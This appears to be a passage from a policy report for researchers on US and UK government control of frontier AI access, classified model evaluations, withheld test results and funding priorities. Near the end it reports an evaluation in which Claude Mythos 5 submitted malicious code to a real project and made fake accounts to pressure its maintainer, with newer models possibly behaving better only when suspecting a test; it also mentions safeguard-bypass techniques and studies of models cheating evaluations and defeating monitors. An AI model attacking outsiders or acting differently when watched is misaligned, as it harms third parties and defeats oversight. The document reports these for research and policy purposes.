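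On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened access to Fable 5 the next day.

The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to make the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the President's executive order of 2 June. Another model could become unavailable to researchers in the same way.

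### What the shutdown meant for outside research

For about 18 days, no outside safety researcher of any nationality could use Fable 5. A team that started a study when the model came out would have had three days of data before losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

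The order also covered people whose job is to find faults in such models. AISI, the US government and private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Under the order, AISI's British staff would have needed a licence to continue this work. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

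Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who misses the notice could record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, and results from before and after the shutdown may not be comparable.

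### Do nationality controls make dangerous models safer?

The case for controls starts from the damage a hostile government could do with an advanced model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Mythos 5 is much more capable, and Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A state that can cut off access within hours may prevent attacks that a slower process would allow.

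Controls on closed models can also protect an advantage over open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most severe type of exploit, while the best closed models did so on about 20 tasks on average. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what someone could do after getting past them. Foreign attackers who did so would gain capabilities they can't yet get from a model they can download.

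Critics reply that nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. An American criminal can misuse a model, and a foreign spy can use an American's account. The controls also keep out people who could find and fix the faults. Given the workforce figures, a company that excludes its foreign staff may lose a large part of its safety team. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that sudden restrictions push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no government can recall. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released one the day after the order and promoted its borderless access.

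The critics have the stronger argument in the June case. The reported technique consisted of prompts, so Americans could use it as easily as foreigners. Even if Anthropic could have separated its users by nationality, every American would have kept access to a model with faulty safeguards. A new classifier fixed the problem for everyone. The order made that repair harder by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the model. Mayer Brown points out that the exemption of 26 June covered Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the model with the reported fault.

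According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department recalled a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, which makes the order harder to defend. The department may have had other evidence that it could not publish, but outsiders cannot judge that.

Supporters can still point out that within three weeks of the order, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models. A threat of export controls may well have sped this up, though a formal warning to the company might have achieved the same without denying British testers access to the model.

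The case for nationality controls is stronger for sharing a model's weights than for providing access to the model over the internet. Once a foreign government has copied the weights, nobody can take them back. A company that provides access over the internet can watch for misuse, block an account or change the safeguards, so it would make more sense to vet individual testers and log what they do, whatever their nationality.

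### Arranging the work

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Everyone on the team can use them, and no government can cut off access to a copy the team already has. They suit research on general questions, such as how to detect deception from a model's internal activity. But the best open models are some months behind the closed ones, so a result may not hold for the most capable systems. If the team retrains a model and keeps the new weights private, it should check the rules again, because the original's publication does not cover the modified version.

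A team studying a particular closed model needs a plan in case it loses access. The team should record the exact version, save every answer and name a substitute model in its protocol. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to list everyone who can reach a model, including through software that calls it automatically, and a university could do the same. A coding tool that automatically switches to the newest model could give a foreign student access without the university knowing.

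If only a small part of the project is classified or controlled, the university can split the work between an open team and a restricted team. The open team could design a test on public models, and the restricted team could then run it on the sensitive one. They need a written rule about what the restricted team can send back, such as an overall score without the prompts. The people who designed the test then can't see why it failed. The university must also avoid excluding more people than the law requires. For example, it may break American employment law if it bars permanent residents from work that export law allows them to do.

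A licence makes sense when the project depends on one person and the technology will stay the same for a while. The organisation that would release the technology has to apply. In the June case that would have been Anthropic, so a university could have done little for its students. The application describes the person, the technology and the precautions against further release. The bureau is supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the case upwards, but that period can be paused while it waits for information, and the company may have replaced the model before a decision arrives. A licence can also carry conditions on sharing results, and the university's export office should check whether these are compatible with the project's fundamental-research status before accepting them.

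It is often safest to keep the controlled part out of the main grant. Suppose a team wants to study deception in open-weight models and also examine the private weights of one unreleased model. It could put the second study under a separate agreement, with its own staff, computers and budget, and design the first study so that it can finish without the second. Doctoral students who might need a licence or a clearance should base their theses on the open study, because they could lose years of work on the private weights if the company or the government withdrew permission.

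## Taking part in classified evaluations

A researcher with the right clearance can help a government test AI models for dangerous abilities. Testers get early access to models and can use information that no private funder could give them, but officials decide how much of the work others may read. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, according to press reports.

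### Why governments classify some tests

Officials may classify a test because of its material, its methods or its results.

The most obvious reason to classify an evaluation is that it contains dangerous material. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, the testers need an answer key, and many of the right answers are secret by law. Tests that use unfixed software flaws pose a similar problem, because a leak would show criminals where to break in. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this by using 41 flaws with known fixes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model being tested receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. A test with unpatched flaws would be more realistic, but few people could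 safely hold a copy.

Test methods can reveal what an agency knows. If the NSA tested models on the kinds of intrusion it carries out abroad, the list of tasks would show foreign governments what to defend against. Results can be dangerous even when the test is public. A finding that one commercial model is unusually good at a step in making a weapon would show a terrorist which model to use.

Testers can sometimes evaluate a model without writing a dangerous answer key. CAISI uses a private set of sensitive biology questions to measure whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. It can publish these scores, but a detailed wrong answer can score as well as working instructions.

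Many tests are private without being classified. Models learn from text on the internet, so they may have memorised the answers to a public test. CAISI therefore keeps the tasks in PortBench, its test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, private. A researcher who hears that a test is secret may want to ask whether it is classified, because the rules differ. An agency can release a private test whenever it likes, and outsiders can work on one under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Working on a classified test requires a clearance, and leaking it can be a crime.

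### How a CAISI evaluation works

An evaluation of an American company's model starts with an agreement. The agreements CAISI signed on 5 May 2026 cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement did not include the terms, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a company can delay or block a report.

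The company then gives CAISI access to the model, often with reduced safeguards. Commercial models usually have both model-level safeguards, which are refusals learned in training, and system-level safeguards, which are separate filters that check requests and answers. When CAISI compared American models with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, it tested the American models' capabilities with the filters off and the trained refusals still active. A model that refuses a task scores nothing for it, so even these results may understate what someone could do with the model after removing both kinds of safeguard.

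In that comparison, CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. A company that runs the model being tested may be able to record the questions, so testers who want to use classified questions need a copy of the model in an approved facility, or some other way to keep the questions from the company.

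Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A person can therefore work on a CAISI test while answering to the Energy Department or the Pentagon, whose rules on publication may differ from NIST's. Testers who work in a classified facility can't take their notes home.

Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. CyberScoop reported, for example, that OpenAI learned of two new vulnerabilities in its AI agent through its work with NIST. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking agents, which could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier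 AI developers to improve model security* describes similar collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI.

This feedback can make a model safer even if nothing is published, which may be enough for a tester who mainly wants faults fixed. An academic who needs to publish has to find out before starting who decides whether results can be released.

### How many evaluations CAISI has published

CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations by 5 May, but NIST's website and the individual reports show only six evaluations of particular models published under CAISI's name by early December 2026.

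| Date of report | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint report with AISI) | Moonshot AI |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |

Only three of these reports had appeared by the May announcement. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor had also published two joint reports with the British institute, one on a Claude model from Anthropic and one on OpenAI's o1.

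NIST's figure of 40 evaluations appears to count tests under agreements with developers, while all six reports concern Chinese models that anyone could download or use. The two groups may not overlap at all, so it would be wrong to say that CAISI had published three of the 40. If they don't overlap, CAISI had published no separate report, under that name, on any of the 40. Companies sometimes mention government tests in the documents they release with a new model, but they choose what to include.

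### What a public report contains

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, shows what readers can learn from a full report. CAISI ran nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. These are some of the scores:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
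|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics, but did much worse on the two tests whose questions are not public. It was level with models about two months old according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

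CAISI produced a single ranking using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and gives the model an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

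CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek's model with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The report lists the chips, the settings and the limits on how much text a model could process per task. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the graduate science test.

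Readers can use these details to question the conclusion. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so a single abstract reasoning test counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. Someone who cares mainly about software could weight the scores differently and reach a different conclusion. CAISI also disclosed that it estimated the cybersecurity score from a sample of tasks, and that its scores on one public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

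### From the May agreements to the November reports

Four days after publishing this evaluation, CAISI announced its new agreements with companies. Its position weakened soon after, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order gave the job of developing a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities to three other bodies: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the order with its researchers' comments in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

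The process sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting several other officials. The order doesn't list anyone from CAISI or the Commerce Department among those officials, but it gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, an advisory role in the wider scheme.

The same three bodies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a company ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

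The administration had previously wanted as little AI regulation as possible. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes its more cautious approach partly to Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws and partly to a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal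 that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control letter. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

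CAISI published again on 17 July, when it released the assessment of GLM-5.2 that it had finished on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). The joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) date CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model to 17 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Either officials had relaxed the instruction by July, or it had never covered Chinese models.

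The White House finished the new framework around the beginning of August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It then sued to enforce the request, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

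The government's first response was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussions. In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

- The text of the framework.
- The terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.
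- The documents that identify the "trusted partners".
- The legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

On 30 October the national cyber director's office refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), one of the records is a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The office withheld it under the Act's exemptions for classified information (Exemption 1), information that another law protects (Exemption 3), and internal deliberations and legal advice (Exemption 5). A company may therefore be following a framework that its own uncleared staff can't read.

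On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. According to the report, carried by ABC News, members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed.

CAISI published reports on Chinese models in July and September, so the claim that it had stopped publishing is too broad. NIST's site also lists later guidance on handling incidents during AI testing and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things, which is open for comment until February 2027. The clearest gap is in separate reports on American models, but that gap existed before June, so the instruction cannot explain all of it. Nobody outside government knows how many reports the centre would have released without the instruction.

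### What readers lose without the reports

Other researchers can't repeat an evaluation they haven't read. With the GLM-5.2 report, an outside team could download the same model, run the public tests and compare scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which agrees with CAISI's overall estimate. On longer simulated attacks, however, AISI found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. Because both institutes published their results, readers can see that the model was weaker at sustained attacks than a single score would suggest.

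Publication also helps people find errors. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released less than a week later, gave it 24%. The difference may come from a new run or a different setup, and it doesn't change the ranking, but a reader who notices it can ask why the scores differ. If both numbers had gone only to officials, the people with time to compare them might never have seen them.

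Comparing models also becomes harder. The July assessment named the American models in its tables. Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 led on the cybersecurity puzzles by 71% to 66%. A hospital choosing a model to help defend its network might care which of these skills its supplier tested. The text of the Kimi K3 report, however, gives results for the "most cyber-capable" American models as a group rather than for each model.

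The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, where a federal agency crashes cars and publishes the results. Buyers can then avoid dangerous cars, and manufacturers have a reason to improve them. A confidential report to an AI company may also lead to a fix, but customers can't press for one if they don't know about the fault.

### The case for secrecy and the objections

Officials have given few public reasons for the pause. According to Gizmodo, it came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A stronger argument for the pause is timing. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A public report during those months describing exactly which attacks the model could complete would have shown criminals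 and foreign agencies what to look for before engineers had fixed the flaws.

A published threshold would also be easy to exploit. A developer could train a model to score just below it, or divide a dangerous ability between two products. The NSA may set the threshold using what it knows about foreign hackers and weak points in American networks, and explaining the number would reveal some of that knowledge. Companies also hand over unreleased models voluntarily. If each test risked bad publicity, some might refuse, and the government would learn less.

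Budd accepted part of this argument. He called the NSA's expertise "critical" and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he objected that open findings help later researchers, and that American companies already benefit from working with a range of outside testers. He also valued CAISI's public comparisons with Chinese models, including its reports of security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, because businesses can use them to avoid unsafe products. That last point supports publishing reports on foreign models more than reports on American ones, since reports on American models might help competitors.

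James Sanders, one of the CNAS commentators, called the classified process unusual. He noted that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. He also said any threshold must either rise over time to cover only the most advanced models, or stay fixed and cover a growing share of all models. Classification lets officials choose either approach, but the public has to trust that they choose well.

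Daniel Remler, also at CNAS, asked why CAISI wasn't at least a joint leader of the process, given its experience. He accepted that the NSA had the technical skill, but worried that putting an intelligence agency in charge would send the wrong message to allies who might buy American AI. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri noted that the order doesn't settle what happens if a company disputes its model's designation, and thought the voluntary system gave too much power to a few companies. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that criteria known only to powerful officials and companies were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

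The officials' arguments justify keeping test questions secret and delaying some results, but they are a much weaker case for withholding a general score on a model that has been on sale for months. The fear of helping attackers is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's recent reports, which identify highly cyber-capable models that people can download and whose safeguards users can remove. Officials could answer that defenders urgently need to know about such models because nobody can withdraw them. That is a good reason to publish, but defenders also need to know about American models.

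### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

In its 2024 approach to evaluations, AISI said it would publish selected results, leaving out commercial, sensitive or national security information. It would also keep details of its methods confidential to stop people from manipulating the tests.

The AI Security Institute still publishes a good deal. Its posts from July 2026 cover cheating by models during evaluations and attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. In August it reported a failure in its own cyber tests, during which OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) describes the incident and says the institute changed its procedures as a result.

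In September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI, like CAISI, depends on OpenAI for voluntary access, so an institute can publish critical findings about a company even when it relies on that company's goodwill.

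AISI holds back other results, at least for a time. Its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed models in cyber ability came out in July and put the gap at four to seven months. AISI published this alongside an earlier internal estimate of six to ten months, for models released between January and September 2025. The comparison showed that the gap was narrowing, but the earlier estimate would have been more useful to anyone planning a defence in 2025 if AISI had published it then.

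For more sensitive abilities, UK AISI often publishes trends instead of details. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts models' success at simplified versions of dangerous tasks, such as copying themselves to other computers, by release date. Readers can see how fast the ability is growing without getting instructions. But because AISI chooses which findings to release, readers can't tell whether the published results are typical of all its tests.

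### Ways to split the work

Researchers and officials can often keep the dangerous parts of an evaluation secret and still release enough for outsiders to judge it. They should agree on what to release before testing starts, because arguing for publication is harder once everyone knows whether the result is embarrassing.

Keeping only the questions secret is usually the least harmful restriction. CAISI did this for one cyber test in its GLM-5.2 report. It withheld the test's 30 malicious requests but described what they covered, how it scored the answers and how it chose the most effective of 30 public techniques for getting round safeguards. Testers can also publish a few harmless sample questions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. If officials release the questions later, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm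 that these are the ones the testers used, but until then readers have to trust the scoring.

Delayed publication suits a result that is dangerous only until someone fixes the fault. The agreement could set a date, perhaps 90 days after the developer receives the findings, and require an official to give written reasons for any extension. Without a date, results tend to stay secret. American officials normally classify information for ten years if they can't name an earlier date or event for its release, and by then the model will probably be out of use. Delay doesn't help with a flaw in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

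When the details have to stay secret for longer, officials can release an unclassified summary. A useful summary would include the model and version, which safeguards were off, the number of attempts, the margin of error, and a note that the testers had left something out. Readers learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "the model posed no unacceptable risk", since they don't know what risk the officials would accept. Testers should ask to draft the summary, or at least to check it, because an official who didn't run the test may simplify a finding until it is wrong.

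A small panel of outside academics with security clearances could read the classified report, examine a sample of the model's answers and publish a short statement on whether the methods were sound and the summary fair. One precedent is JASON, a group of independent scientists, many of them cleared, that has advised the US government since 1960. Reviewers would need protection from dismissal over an unwelcome conclusion. They would also take on the secrecy duties that come with access, and in the United States nearly all of them would have to be citizens.

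Executive Order 13526, the main American order on classification, forbids officials to classify information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment. It also lets a reviewer with authorised access challenge a classification they believe is improper. The challenge normally stays inside the government, so it won't help a researcher publish on time.

A university researcher joining such a project should ask for a written list of what she can publish whatever the result. It might include the general method, the tools she wrote before getting access and any tests she ran on public models. If officials can't agree to any of that, she can still do useful work for the government, but she should treat the job as public service and base her publications on other research.

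## Checking which risks the funder will pay to have studied

Even if a grant agreement lets researchers publish everything they find, the funder has already chosen which questions to pay for. Applicants can judge this influence in advance by comparing the funder's stated priorities with the work it has funded and published.

### How funders steer research without banning topics

A call for proposals limits which risks a funder will pay to have studied. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI also welcomed ideas outside its detailed list of problems, provided they addressed one of these questions. An economist or a mathematician could easily have met that condition. No rule excluded lawyers, but one who wanted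 to study how police forces use AI would have struggled to meet it.

The selection process narrows the field further. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60. It had planned one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. Assessors who have to sort 800 applications in a week will probably favour those that plainly match the call, so applicants have a good reason to borrow its wording.

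AISI's eligibility rules also required researchers to be based at a university, non-profit or company, so an independent researcher would have needed a host organisation. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Another useful check is who advises the funder. UK AISI lists seven experts who guide the Alignment Project's direction. Most are computer scientists or cognitive scientists, and one runs Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. AISI doesn't describe any of them as a specialist in law, policing or civil liberties. Another adviser is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won a grant. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. Separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but AISI's announcement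 didn't explain how it handled conflicts of interest.

Companies have a say as well. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. A team applying to study how AI companies lobby governments would be asking some of those companies to help pay for the work.

Whether a grant can be renewed affects what researchers study next. In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open in the summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. A team whose grant is about to end can't wait for a scheme that may never open, so if the only money on offer is for work on cyberattacks, some of its members will apply for it.

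Applicants also learn which wording helps them win grants. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether chatbots give worse advice to people who write in regional dialects. AISI would probably consider this a study of bias and reject it. She could instead propose to test whether unusual spelling and grammar get past a model's safeguards. That study could use the same model and many of the same sentences, but she would be counting successful attacks instead of bad advice. She might get the grant, but she would not answer her original question.

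### What the British renaming removed

Before February 2025 the British institute worked mainly on dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control over advanced AI, and partly on misinformation and bias (Meyer, 2025). When the government renamed it, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's social effects, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

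Ministers denied that much had changed. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". In the UK government announcement, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start.

The institute's published work largely supports them. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 23 posts from 2024, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or freedom of speech. That year the institute mostly wrote about how to test models, how to argue that a system is safe, and what its first tests had found. The renaming therefore seems to have removed a stated aim more than an active line of published research. That still matters to applicants, because they can cite a broad aim when they propose work the institute hasn't done before.

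The government also said that bias research would continue elsewhere. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to his department's work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. But the challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 for all its winners combined, less than the average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000. The department that ran it has since been broken up.

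In the same letter, Kyle cited an international report led by Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. This kept risks from the models within the institute's remit. A security institute could easily have left them out, since they don't have to involve an enemy or a criminal. Alignment researchers can cite the letter if an official suggests that their work isn't about security.

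### The March 2025 instructions to American partners

The American change affected a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits that the US institute set up in 2023 to develop measurements and guidelines for AI. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which they contribute staff, data or equipment and the government cannot pay them.

In early March 2025, NIST sent members a new version of the agreement. In it, NIST told partner scientists to stop using the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" when setting out their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) connected the changes at NIST to the President's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI.

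NIST's later documents are consistent with this account. By October 2026 NIST was inviting new members to offer expertise in eleven areas, and the list included none of the three phrases. It included security vulnerabilities, economic analysis, and explainability and interpretability (working out why a system produced a result). A researcher who examines a model's internal workings to detect deception could still join, but would have to describe the work without using the field's usual name.

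The new wording showed members what the government wanted from the partnership, and that alone may change what a university offers. It did not forbid them to study fairness with other money or to use the word in their papers. NIST (2026) went further in May, when it renamed the consortium and said that existing members might have to sign amendments reflecting its "refocused direction".

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* also limits members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph, which mentions "innovative and secure" AI but not safe AI. Members who plan to publish an opinion piece or something similar have to send NIST the draft for clearance. A university that objected to the narrower scope might therefore need NIST's approval to explain why.

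It is difficult to tell which projects ended as a result. FedScoop reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can't compare its work before and after March 2025.

Some of the unwelcome subjects survived because they were useful to the intelligence agencies. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Yet one of the consortium's six planned groups has "bias effects" in its name and covers misinformation. It works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. The government's support for research on misinformation that could mislead analysts may not extend to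 misinformation that could mislead voters.

Executive Order 14409 is narrower still, since the classified testing process it created in June 2026 measures only models' cyber abilities. Other federal testing can go beyond cybersecurity, because CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons. But NIST's description of that remit mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with foreign adversaries' systems, so it offers less support to a researcher who suspects an American model of hiding its aims.

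### Research that goes beyond hostile attackers

The Alignment Project is the best evidence that a security institute will pay for wider research. AISI says that the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and it described three of them in its announcement:

| Project | Subject | What the researchers plan to do |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero's Scientist AI | Honesty and oversight | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read |
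| Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues | Economics of control | Work out which rules and incentives keep AI systems in check, and what the systems should remember or forget |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford | Predictable training | Test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make models easier to steer |

None of these projects depends on a threat from a terrorist, a criminal or a foreign government. A university could have described all three as AI safety research in 2023 without changing anything important. AISI was evidently willing to fund fairly abstract work, even though the call used the phrase "collective security".

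The awards vary more in academic discipline than in the risks they cover. An economist, a physicist and a computer scientist may use very different methods, but the Alignment Project pays all of them to make AI systems do what people intend. These awards are not evidence that AISI would also fund research on discrimination, unemployment or surveillance.

AISI's own studies of persuasion cover a different risk, which is close to the subject of free speech. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published a study in *Science* of what makes chatbots politically persuasive. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across more than 700 political issues. Additional training and better prompts made the models considerably more persuasive but also tended to make their claims less accurate. That the government allowed this study suggests it is not trying to keep its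 security institute away from politics.

The work continued in 2026, on topics other than political opinions. In April, AISI published a paper on how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user. In June, it released a five-language test of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. AISI says it has also studied how much AI speeds up common office tasks, and that its partnership with Google DeepMind covers AI's effects on the economy.

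In October 2026 UK AISI published an investigation into the cyber-test failure it had disclosed in August. During the test, in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to AISI, no harm resulted.

The investigators replayed the situation to find out why the model had attacked. It attacked no less often when they told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected a test.

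The investigation is useful evidence about AISI as a funder, because AISI published findings that embarrassed both itself and an AI company. It also shows why security and alignment are hard to separate. AISI was measuring what a human attacker could do with the model, and found that the model would attack an outsider without being told to. AISI said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", MLex reported. But a cyber test can only reveal failures of this general kind, and would not have revealed, for example, that a model gives worse medical advice to women.

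### Do security arguments weaken safety standards?

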